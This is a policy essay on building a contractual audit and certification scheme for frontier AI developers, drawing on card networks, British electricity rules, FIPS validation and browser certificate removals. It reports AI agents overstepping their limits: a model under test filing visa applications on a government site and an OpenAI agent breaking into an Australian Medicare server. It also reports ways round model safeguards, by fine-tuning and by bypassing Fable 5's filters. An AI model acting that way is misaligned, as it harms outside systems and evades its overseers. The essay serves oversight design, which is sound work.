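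The definition of an audit also became narrower. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as covered audits, but the signed acts leave those assessments out.

AB 1405, the registration law, also restricts conflicts of interest (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as one. It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The signed act bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an examiner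 could finish a favourable report and apply to the developer days later.

The audit report must describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which would help a reader judge how much weight to give the findings. The auditor must give the report to the client, but the act does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The state agency may investigate after a complaint, and may remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. The act protects auditors' employees who report misconduct, but it does not provide for routine back-checks. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the conflict rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

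According to Mondaq, the state must publish criteria for SB 813's voluntary tier of IVOs by May 2027, a deadline that an executive order moved up from 2028. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, staff and independence, and it must have procedures for suspending an IVO over problems such as conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. A developer may pay an IVO at reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying only for a favorable report, but it doesn't prevent one from paying in full for an unfavorable report and hiring a different IVO the next year.

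Designation gives an IVO and its clients little legal advantage. Mondaq reads the act as suggesting that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it calls the exact meaning unclear. An audit counts in court if it was performed to a standard identified under the act. The act does not say that the auditor must be an IVO or that the developer must have passed. A court would presumably also want to see the findings, and a bad report could help the victim more than the developer.

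Connecticut has chosen a stronger incentive for developers to seek certification. Weil describes a pilot there in which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. This also gives developers more reason to look for a certifier that will grant them a certificate.

California's acts let developers choose their auditors but do not stop them from giving up that choice. Several developers could agree to pay into a common fund, accept a registered auditor assigned by lottery, and let a second firm repeat part of the work.

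## Writing the scheme contract

Developers that agree to share a fund and a lottery might keep to the agreement only until an examiner's finding costs one of them money. A scheme contract therefore has to settle in advance what the examiner may see, who is told about a problem, what the penalty for a breach is and whether a developer can leave.

### What a contract adds to a statute

A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agree, but legislatures are slow to change details and cautious about granting intrusive powers. The parties to a contract can promise each other much more. A developer can agree to allow unannounced visits, undergo a test procedure that changes every month, or accept an arbitrator's decision within ten days. It can also consent to an examination by a foreign body whose government could not easily order one.

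But a scheme contract binds only the developers that sign it, and courts limit the penalties it can impose. In the United States, a sum set in advance for a breach must be a reasonable estimate of the loss, and courts generally will not enforce one meant only to deter a breach. English law has been more permissive since 2015, when the UK Supreme Court held that such a sum is unenforceable only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract performed. The difference matters for a safety scheme because its penalties have to deter breaches.

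### How card networks pass a duty to a shop

Visa's rules bind banks. Each shop that takes Visa cards has a contract with a bank that handles its card payments, and most shops have no contract with Visa itself. Visa requires the bank to make sure its shops follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and the bank writes that duty into its contract with each shop. A council that five card networks set up in 2006 maintains the standard and approves assessors, but each network enforces the standard through its own rules.

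One requirement forbids a shop from keeping a card's security code, even encrypted, after the bank has authorised the payment. An assessor can search the shop's databases and logs for stored codes. A shop that takes more than six million Visa payments a year needs a full assessment every year, usually from an outside assessor that it chooses and pays. Most small shops assess themselves with a questionnaire.

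If thieves steal card numbers from a shop, Visa can charge the shop's bank, which then recovers the money under its contract with the shop. The shop can eventually lose the right to take cards. Because the bank has to pay first, it has a reason to check its shops, and Visa does not have to pursue millions of them.

The shoe retailer Genesco challenged this arrangement in 2013. After a data breach, Visa had charged Genesco's two banks about $13.3 million, and the banks had passed the cost on to Genesco. Only about $10,000 of this was for fines for breaking the standard, and most of the rest was to compensate the banks that had issued the cards. Genesco had no contract with Visa, so it relied largely on rights its banks had transferred to it. It argued that the charges were penalties that contract law does not allow. The case settled, so no court gave a final ruling.

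An AI scheme could use the same chain for contractors. The contractor that accidentally connected Anthropic's test environment to the internet would have had no duties under a scheme unless its contract with Anthropic repeated the scheme's rules. A scheme contract should require each developer to impose its own containment and record-keeping duties on every contractor that runs its models, and to answer for a contractor's breach as if the developer had committed it.

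It is harder to find an equivalent of the shop's bank, which can afford to pay and depends on staying in the network. A cloud company that rents computers to a developer comes closest. But Google and Microsoft rent out computers and also develop models, so they would be guaranteeing their competitors' conduct.

### The Balancing and Settlement Code

British electricity firms trade power in half-hour blocks before they know exactly how much they will produce or use. Meters later show the differences, and the Balancing and Settlement Code sets the rules for working out who owes what. The code has applied in England and Wales since 2001 and in Scotland since 2005, and a company called Elexon administers it.

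The Code is a contract, but the main firms have to sign it. Generating or supplying electricity without a licence or an exemption is a crime, and the licences require holders to join and comply with the Code. A firm that breaks the Code therefore risks both the contract's penalties and action by the regulator, Ofgem, which can fine a licence holder up to 10% of its turnover. A licence condition also covers firms that enter the market later, whereas open banking's duties came from an order to nine named banks.

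Each firm signs a short framework agreement that commits it to the Code as amended from time to time, so it does not have to sign again when the rules change. Any party can propose a change, and so can Citizens Advice, which represents consumers. A panel of industry, consumer and independent members considers each proposal. Ofgem decides on the important ones, judging them against written objectives, and the panel can settle minor ones itself. No firm has a veto, but the objectives give some protection against arbitrary changes.

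Under the Code, trading firms also post cash or a bank's letter of credit against what they may come to owe, and Elexon can draw on it if they default.

An AI scheme could copy most of these arrangements, but the United States has no licence for frontier developers that Congress could make conditional on joining. Elexon can also correct a wrong bill months later, whereas an AI scheme could not undo the theft of a model's weights.

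### Who signs, and what the examiner may see

Since every developer signs the same published text, the contract should also forbid side letters. The company that signs must be able to bind its affiliates, and its parent should guarantee any penalties, so that a developer can't join through a subsidiary with no assets. When a developer joins, the scheme's administrator should sign for all the existing parties, as Elexon does under the British Code, so that the newcomer doesn't need its rivals' consent.

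The contract also has to settle whether developers owe their duties to one another or only to the scheme owner. If developers owed duties to one another, one that had held back a model could sue a rival that had cheated, even if the scheme owner was too timid to act. But developers might use such lawsuits to obtain each other's secrets. A safer rule would let a developer demand an investigation and read the reasons for its outcome, while only the scheme owner could impose penalties.

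A contract that promises examiners "reasonable access" would invite an argument at every visit. A better contract would list what the examiner can have, including versions of a model with its safeguards off, the logs of test environments, records of computing use and interviews with staff, and set a deadline for each. A developer that missed a deadline would fail that check unless an independent referee accepted its excuse, because otherwise a developer that expects a bad finding does better by stalling. For example, if the contract allows two working days for logs and the examiner asks for some on Monday, the developer has until Wednesday evening to provide them.

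### Secrets and incidents

The confidentiality clause should protect the developer's weights, its unreleased products and findings that would help an attacker, without letting the developer control the examiner's conclusions. OpenAI could do that when METR needed its approval to publish on GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer might have ten working days to mark passages that contain a protected secret, and a referee with the right clearance could settle disagreements in another five. The examiner would then publish the report, showing where it had left something out. The clause should also let the examiner tell the supervising agency everything and let employees report wrongdoing.

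A contract can define an incident more broadly than the state laws do. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models under test submitted a visa application through a public form on the State Department's website in May 2026 and 19 more in August. Anthropic told the department in October. The department had processed none of the applications and nobody was hurt, so the California and Illinois definitions would probably not have covered the case. The White House then announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents, but its statement specified no penalty for failing to do so.

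A scheme contract could cover any case in which a model uses a system without authority, in testing or in service, at the developer or a contractor. The developer would have to give notice within 24 hours after any employee or contractor has reason to suspect an incident. It should also have to search its logs every week, because the 24 hours might never start if nobody looks for incidents. A competent weekly search would probably have found the first visa application in May. The notice should go to the scheme owner and the affected outsider. The other developers should receive a version without commercial secrets, because their models may be doing the same thing.

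### Changing the rules

If developers vote on the rules, a few of them can block stricter ones. With five developers and a two-thirds majority requirement, any two could block a change. But letting the scheme owner change the rules alone is risky too, because American courts sometimes refuse to enforce an agreement that one side can rewrite at will. The British Code avoids both problems by having an outside regulator judge changes against objectives that everybody accepted on joining.

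An AI scheme would need to change its technical rules faster than that. New test procedures and stricter thresholds could take effect 14 days after publication unless the public supervisor objected. Looser thresholds would take effect only after the supervisor approved them. Any rule that proved needlessly strict would burden developers, so they should be able to demand a review after three months.

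### Sanctions and disputes

Penalties should start low enough that the scheme owner will not hesitate to use them. The developer might first have to write a plan for repairing a fault, then pay for extra tests. If it still did not comply, the scheme owner could publish the breach, impose a fine, delay the developer's next release and finally exclude it from the scheme. A developer that hid a fault should go straight to the later penalties. Under Thomas's design for an SRO, a contested finding first goes through a process aimed at settlement and repair. Only the rare disputes that this process cannot resolve go to a formal hearing, and appeals would follow much the same route as FINRA's.

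A scheme without a statute would have to rely mainly on arbitration. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitrators' awards under the 1958 New York Convention, which would help if the developer and the scheme owner were in different countries. Arbitration is normally private, so the contract should require the scheme owner to publish decisions with any secrets removed.

Restrictions on a dangerous model have to stay in force during an appeal, so mistaken orders will harm some developers. If a week's delay costs a developer $50 million, a mistaken order lasting four weeks costs it $200 million. A scheme owner that had to repay such a sum would rarely dare to issue an order. The contract should therefore make the scheme owner liable only for bad faith, and in return guarantee the developer a ruling on its appeal within days.

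### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a developer would gain *G* by releasing a model before finishing the required tests. The scheme detects such a breach with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *F*. On average the developer gains *G* − *pF*, so a breach loses money only if *F* exceeds *G*/*p*. If an early release is worth $200 million and the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty has to exceed $800 million.

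Few existing penalties are that large. The table shows the maximum penalty under several laws for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. It includes British energy law, which does not cover AI, to show the effect of a larger percentage.

| Law | Largest penalty for this developer | Chance of detection needed to deter a $200 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No chance is high enough |
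| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover | $600 million | Above 33% |
| British energy law, 10% of turnover | $2 billion | Above 10% |

At a 25% chance of detection, a 3% penalty costs the developer $150 million on average, leaving it with a gain of $50 million. The state penalties hardly affect the calculation. A court could count several violations in one early release, but at $3 million each it would have to find more than 250 of them.

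Raising the chance of detection is probably cheaper than raising the penalty. If examiners caught half of all breaches, a penalty just above $400 million would be enough to deter them. Even a moderately deep audit costs only a million dollars or slightly more, so the clauses on access may deter more than the clause on fines.

The scheme could also delay a developer's next release instead of fining it. If the developer released a model four weeks early and had a 25% chance of being caught, the delay would have to be more than 16 weeks to deter this. The scheme owner would not need to estimate what a week was worth, provided it was worth about the same for both models. But customers would have to wait too, and the rule would need an exception for urgent security repairs.

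Developers also need a reason to report their own breaches. A developer that has already released early will report itself only if the penalty for doing so is lower than the expected penalty for staying silent. With a full penalty of $1 billion and a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $250 million, so the reduced penalty for reporting must be below that. It must also exceed the $200 million gain from early release, or a developer could release early, confess and keep some of the gain. A reduced penalty of $220 million would work. An accidental breach that brought no gain could carry a much smaller penalty, which would encourage developers to report accidents.

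These sums assume that the developer correctly estimates its gain and its chance of being caught, and an overconfident developer might not be deterred. They also conflict with the American rule against contractual penalties, since $1 billion for an unfinished test would look like a punishment rather than an estimate of loss. Fines on that scale would probably need a statute. A scheme based only on contract would have to rely more on withdrawing things that only it provides, such as its certificate, and on charges that compensate victims.

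### Leaving the scheme, and people outside it

If a developer could resign at any time, it could leave the day before it was fined. A licensed electricity firm can't leave the British Code while its licence obliges it to belong. An AI scheme that no licence obliges developers to join might instead require twelve months' notice and keep earlier penalties in force after a developer leaves. Examiners should also be able to keep checking any model the developer trained while it was a member, for as long as the developer uses that model. The developer could post a deposit on joining and get it back only after a final examination.

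Most people a frontier model might harm would not be parties to the contract. If a member's model broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could not normally sue for breach of the scheme's rules. Since 1999, English law has let a contract give outsiders the right to sue if it identifies them by name, class or description, but companies often exclude that right. American courts also let outsiders enforce some promises that were meant to benefit them.

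After thieves stole card data from the supermarket chain Schnucks, banks that had issued the cards sued the company for their losses. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 2018, largely because the banks had joined card networks with their own compensation rules. A hospital would not have agreed to any such rules, so the scheme contract should state expressly that it keeps whatever rights the ordinary law gives it. The contract could also create a fund that pays victims a limited sum without proof of negligence and leaves them free to sue for the rest.

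### Why a developer would sign

A licence condition is the strongest reason to sign the scheme contract, because a developer cannot refuse it and stay in business. But it requires legislation. The other possible reasons depend more on each developer's circumstances.

The government could buy only from scheme members. But if federal sales earned a developer $100 million in profit a year, a single early release worth $200 million would make up for two years without them. Officials can also use procurement to penalize caution. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Anthropic evidently put its own limits above government sales, and another developer might give up those sales to avoid a safety rule.

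Cloud companies could refuse to rent computers to developers outside the scheme. This would be very effective, but only against developers that have no data centres of their own. Thomas similarly suggests a law forbidding cloud hosts and resellers to offer foreign models unless the SRO has certified that they comply. If cloud companies agreed to refuse without a law requiring it, their agreement could be an illegal boycott.

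Insurers could make membership a condition of cover, but a developer would care only if it needed the insurance. Protection from lawsuits might matter more. Under Ball's proposal, a certified developer would lose its protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if its private regulator revoked it for non-compliance. Ball also suggests a version that would protect developers fully only for smaller incidents, for example those with less than $500 million of property damage. That version suits a safety scheme better, because a developer could still face lawsuits over a catastrophe. Any version needs legislation, since a contract between a developer and a certifier cannot take away a victim's right to sue.

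Some developers might sign the contract to get a predictable procedure. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. According to Thomas, informal negotiations later ended both restrictions. Developers could plan more easily under a scheme with published tests, deadlines and appeals, but only if the government also agreed to follow it.

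Even a willing developer will hesitate to sign if its rivals stay out. The contract could therefore take effect only after enough developers have signed, for example four of the five leading ones. Each could then sign early without the risk of being bound alone.

### Competition law

American and European law both prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition without sufficient justification, even if every party consents. Visa and Mastercard used to bar their member banks from issuing American Express and Discover cards. The banks had accepted this restriction, but in 2003 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against the rules.

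The clause that lets an AI certification scheme delay a release carries the most legal risk, because under it competitors agree to keep one another's products off the market. The risk is smaller if independent staff apply published safety tests, any qualified developer can join, and each developer decides when to release a model that has passed. The staff should also not share one developer's release plans with another. These precautions make a lawsuit easier to defend against, but they don't rule one out.

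An exemption from Congress would be safer. The Defense Production Act, which Thomas would use for a voluntary agreement, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for actions taken under a government-approved agreement. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The defence covers only what the approved agreement covers, so it would not protect developers that used the agreement's meetings to discuss prices.

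### The testing agreements and the White House Accord

Developers already have two kinds of agreement with the American government. In May 2026 its testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In September President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI.

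NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes substantial access to developers' models. CAISI tests models before and after release and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. But the five companies take part voluntarily, and the announcement mentions no power to delay a model's release.

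The Accord commits each company to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. National Law Review points out that the Accord sets no standards for the auditors' independence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it has no common auditor and no single testing method.

| Clause | Testing agreements | White House Accord |
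|---|---|---|
| Accession | Five developers, each with its own agreement | Six companies and one text |
| Access | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | An outside assessment, with no list of what the assessor may see |
| Publication | At the centre's discretion | No duty to publish |
| Incident notice | None announced | Auditors report to a board committee |
| Rule changes | Renegotiation with each developer | Regular meetings on standards |
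| Penalties | None announced | None |
| Exit | Participation is voluntary | Participation is voluntary |
| Outsiders' rights | None announced | None |

Neither agreement covers every developer. Microsoft has a testing agreement, but its chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Meta signed the Accord but is not one of the five companies with testing agreements. The Accord's sixth signatory, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker.

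The testing agreements also depend on a weak institution. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the centre, now called CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent leader and new instructions to report informally to a White House office. It has stopped publishing its research. A scheme contract could require publication by a fixed date, so that a change in the centre's leadership would not keep results from the public.

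Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times as much money. That pays for better tests, but the institute has no right to insist on them, so it also depends on developers' cooperation. The memoranda of understanding that the British government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 record intentions and are not legally binding.

The Accord could have some legal effect even without penalties. Its signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has brought cases over broken promises about privacy and security. A company might face a similar case if it falsely claimed to have had an outside audit, but probably not if it hired a lenient auditor and truthfully reported doing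 so. The Associated Press notes that developers can also limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

To turn the Accord into a scheme contract, the companies would have to add a common way of appointing auditors, a list of what auditors may see, a duty to publish and penalties for breaking the rules. They could draft these terms at the regular meetings they have promised to hold. But the Accord does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law, so the companies would need an exemption before they agreed on any penalty that delayed a rival's model.

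## Keeping a certificate valid and withdrawing it

A certificate describes a developer as it was during the examination. The developer then trains new models, gives old ones new tools and replaces its safeguards. A scheme needs rules about which of these changes reopen the examination, and a way to withdraw a certificate that the developer's customers rely on.

### A certificate for one version

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data inside phones, routers and cloud services. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use a validated module. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and then NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate, normally for five years.

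The certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains that if the vendor repairs a security fault, the faulty version keeps its certificate and the repaired one has none. NIST strongly recommends installing the repair anyway and having a laboratory test it afterwards through an expedited route. Until then, an agency faces what NIST calls a dilemma, because it must choose between a validated module with a known fault and a safer one without validation.

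Small changes to a validated module take less work to certify than large ones. According to *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020), by the testing laboratory atsec, the previous version of the standard required a full new validation once more than 30% of a module's security-relevant content had changed. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) has separate procedures for rebranding, new operating environments, changes that don't affect security and fixes for published vulnerabilities.

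Even so, reviews take months. The table shows four modules from NIST's public queue, which a module joins only after the laboratory has finished testing it. The dates come mainly from *FIPS 140 MIP entry* and similar pages on sec-certs, a site that archives the queue.

| Module | Joined the queue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Linux 2023 OpenSSL provider | February 2024 | Waited 363 days for its review to begin |
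| Go module, version 1.0.0 | May 2025 | Received a certificate after 342 days |
| Google's Knuckle module | January 2026 | Reached the final stage after 189 days |
| SafeLogic's CryptoComply provider | May 2026 | Still in rounds of comments after six months |

The queue on NIST's *Modules In Process List* shrank from 244 modules in late July to 182 on 24 November 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). Only 12 of the modules listed by name were waiting for a review to start. Eight of those had waited less than a month, though one had waited since August 2025. Most of the delay now comes during the review, and NIST isn't responsible for all of it, because more than a third of the listed modules were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments or resubmit its report.

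NIST had already tried to clear the queue in 2024 by issuing two-year interim certificates after a less rigorous review, as atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* describes. Lawlor (2025), who works for another testing laboratory, said this had not shortened waits much. He estimated that the programme had about 15 people for 236 modules.

A long wait for certification can mean that the certificate covers a version that has already been superseded. This happened with the Go module, which provides encryption for software written in the Go programming language. Its maintainers had already shipped a successor by the time version 1.0.0 received its certificate in April 2026, as Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) reports. The successor was still in comment rounds in mid-November. Users have to choose between the certified version and the newer one.

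A frontier AI scheme would have far fewer applicants, but each examination would be much larger. If an examination took a year, the scheme would mostly certify models that developers had already replaced. This is another reason to certify the organisation and list model versions in a separate schedule.

Expiry dates can cause trouble too. In September 2026 every remaining certificate under the old FIPS standard lost its active status on the same day. FedRAMP, the American programme that approves cloud services for government use, told providers whose replacement modules were still awaiting validation that they could switch to another validated module, stay on the old one or move to the replacement before it was approved, but refused to advise them which to choose. An AI scheme should stagger its expiry dates and extend a certificate when the examiner is late.

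### What should trigger a new examination

An AI scheme could use graded procedures similar to NIST's, with the size of the new examination depending on the kind of change. The triggers below would apply to changes for internal use and testing as well as for public release.

| Change | What the certifier examines | When |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Dangerous abilities, safeguards and containment, in full | Before anyone outside the test team uses it |
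| Further training of a certified model | A fixed set of tests, compared with the certified version; the full set if the results have shifted | Before release |
| New tools or permissions, such as internet access or the power to make payments | What the model can do with them, and whether staff can detect and stop misuse | Before the model gets them |
| Changed safeguards | Attacks on the new safeguards, and legitimate requests they might block | Before a weakening; within days of an urgent repair |
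| Incident | The cause, whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and why earlier checks missed it | Starting within days |

Urgent repairs need the same exception that NIST makes for patches. A developer that discovers a way round its safeguards should block it at once and tell the certifier afterwards. The certifier still has to test the repair, because a change that stops one attack may make another easier.

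The 30% rule would not work for further training. A laboratory can see which parts of an encryption program have changed and what they do, but further training may alter most of a model's weights very slightly, and nobody can tell from the size of the changes whether they matter. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on just ten harmful examples. The trigger has to be a change in behaviour, which the certifier can find only by testing.

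Detecting a change in a model's behavior after retraining can take thousands of tests. Suppose the certified version helps with 1% of a set of dangerous requests and the retrained version helps with 2%. If the certifier sends 1,000 independent requests to each version and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will miss the doubling about four times in ten. With 5,000 requests to each, it will almost never miss it.

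The certifier should also compare each update with the last version it examined in full, not with the previous update. If ten updates in a row each make the model 20% more likely to help with such requests, no single step may look alarming, but the final version will be about six times as likely to help as the version before those updates.

### The Medicare breach

A certifier can respond only to incidents that somebody reports. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual public safeguards. It ran commands on the server without a password, read internal program files and created a small test file. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct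 what followed.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while searching back through billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later, in an email sent at 2.42 in the morning to an address where members of the public can report security faults. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent.

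OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the breach and giving notice of it "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Its chief strategy officer later apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures against rogue agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

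An agency with a vulnerable server needs a warning more than it needs a complete account, though it is understandable that a developer wants to be sure of the facts. A scheme should therefore let the developer mark its 24-hour notice under the scheme contract as unconfirmed and send a full report perhaps two weeks later. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 13 August. The contract's weekly log search might have brought that date forward to late June, though searching billions of runs would have to be largely automatic.

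The email also shows that a notice can be sent without being read. The scheme should keep a list of contacts in each government who can act at any hour, and the developer's duty should end only when one of them confirms receipt. Governments also have work to do, since a faster email from OpenAI would not have prevented the nine-day delay. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review of its procedures for AI incidents, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

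### How browsers withdraw trust

A certifier has to be willing to withdraw a company's certificate when it concludes that the company no longer deserves it. Web browser makers have repeatedly done this to companies with many thousands of customers.

A web certificate is a different kind of certificate, a small file with which a website proves its identity to a browser. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files, and each browser has a list of the authorities it accepts. The browser's maker can remove an authority from the list without a statute or court order, and visitors to websites that use that authority's certificates then see a warning instead of the site.

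Authorities and browser makers write the industry's Baseline Requirements through the CA/Browser Forum. A change needs the support of two thirds of the authorities that vote and more than half of the browser makers. The requirements specify how an authority must check who controls a website. They also require it to cancel a faulty certificate within 24 hours for serious faults and within five days for most others. Each authority must also be audited every year by an outside auditor that it chooses and pays.

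DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but did not warn the public. In late August an Iranian Gmail user noticed a browser warning, and it emerged that somebody had been using the Google certificate to intercept Iranians' connections. Browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within about a day. Investigators later found that some of its servers had no antivirus software and that one login gave access to every machine that issued certificates.

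The removal had no transition period because nobody could tell which certificates were false. But the Dutch government used DigiNotar for its own websites and asked for more time, so Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

After DigiNotar, Google's engineers developed public, searchable logs of certificates from which nobody can quietly delete an entry. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that the issuer has not logged, so a company can find out whether an authority has issued a false certificate in its name.

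*Symantec* was much bigger, with about 30% of valid web certificates in 2015 by Google's count. That year the logs showed that its staff had issued unauthorised test certificates for Google's domains. In January 2017 an independent researcher searched the logs and found more improperly issued certificates. An investigation then showed that Symantec had let outside companies issue certificates without proper supervision, and that it had known of security problems at some of them. Audits of those companies had not revealed the problems.

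Google proposed a penalty in March 2017 and argued publicly with Symantec about it for months. In August 2017, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Under the final plan, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, postponed the last step of its own phase-out because more than 1% of the million most popular websites had still not replaced their certificates.

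*Entrust* lost its place without a break-in or any known victim. In 2024 it admitted that more than 26,000 of its certificates lacked a required link to a policy document. It went on issuing them for a time and resisted cancelling those already in use. In June Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates that Entrust issued after a date in the autumn, which it later set at 11 November. Google cited years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust also had annual audits, but Google relied on the incident reports that authorities must publish. Those reports showed that Entrust kept failing to learn from its mistakes, which an audit of one year's controls could easily miss.

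### Why gradual removal made the threat credible

A company will ignore a threat if it thinks the other side would hurt itself too much by carrying it out. If Chrome had rejected all of Symantec's certificates overnight, a large part of the web would have stopped working, and many users would have blamed Chrome and switched to another browser. So Symantec could reasonably have expected Google to back down.

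Gradual removal moves the burden from the customers to the company. Suppose an authority has 1.2 million certificates in use, each lasting a year, with expiry dates spread evenly. If browsers reject only new certificates, about 100,000 websites a month have to find another supplier, but they would have been renewing then anyway and none goes offline. But the authority loses all its new business from the first day.

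This worked because other authorities could take on the customers, which is harder to arrange among a handful of AI developers. It also worked because the old certificates were mostly genuine. Gradual removal does not help when the danger comes from what customers already have, as it did with DigiNotar.

Short certificates make withdrawal easier still, because the certifier can decline to renew them. The maximum life of a new web certificate fell from 398 to 200 days in March 2026 and will reach 47 days in 2029. Websites can cope because software renews their certificates in minutes. An AI developer's certificate could not be nearly that short without causing a backlog like the one in FIPS validation, but the entry for a single model version might last six months if renewing it required only the fixed comparison tests and a review of incidents.

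### The Fable 5 suspension

The American government used a blunter method on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model, released with extra safeguards for public use. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for all customers, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports.

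The stated reason was national security. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos-level abilities. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

Public accounts describe the order as an export-control directive but don't name the statute behind it. The Commerce Department normally acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and under its regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. That would explain why the order covered Anthropic's own staff. Export law is poorly suited to a safety problem because a way around the safeguards is equally dangerous in the hands of an American criminal, whom the order did not mention.

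On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of Mythos, Fable and future models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

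The suspension proved that a government can take a leading model off the market within a day, which makes future threats more believable. In most other respects it compares poorly with what the browser makers did to Symantec and Entrust. Customers had no time to prepare, and there was no published test for Anthropic to pass. The conditions for lifting the order were negotiated while Anthropic's best products were switched off, which left it little bargaining power, and they also covered models that did not yet exist. A scheme should state in the original decision what the developer must do to end a suspension, and limit those conditions to the fault that caused it.

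### Restrictions short of withdrawal

A hospital or bank that has built a model into its systems may need weeks to replace it. The contract's fines and release delays let these customers keep using the model, but they do not reduce the danger from a model already in use. Several other restrictions can reduce that danger without switching the model off for everyone.

| Restriction | Where something similar exists | When it would help | Weakness |
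|---|---|---|---|
| No new customers | FIPS modules on the "Historical" list, which agencies may keep only in existing systems | The fault is serious but existing users are low-risk | Misuse by current customers continues |
| Return to the previous certified version | Go users who choose the certified module | An update caused the fault | The developer must keep the old version ready to run |
| Removal of particular tools or functions | The cyber functions that developers reserve for vetted users | The danger comes from one ability, such as unsupervised internet access | Customers who rely on that function lose it |
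| Vetted customers only | Mythos 5 after 26 June | The model is dangerous in the wrong hands | Somebody has to choose the customers |

Returning to a previous version looks the most useful for AI. Customers keep a working service, though usually a slightly worse one, and the developer has a strong reason to repair the new version. The scheme should require every developer to keep its last certified version available for a fixed period and to rehearse the switch, since a version that nobody has run for months may fail when customers need it. Rolling back would not help if both versions had the same fault, and some ways of bypassing safeguards probably work on both.

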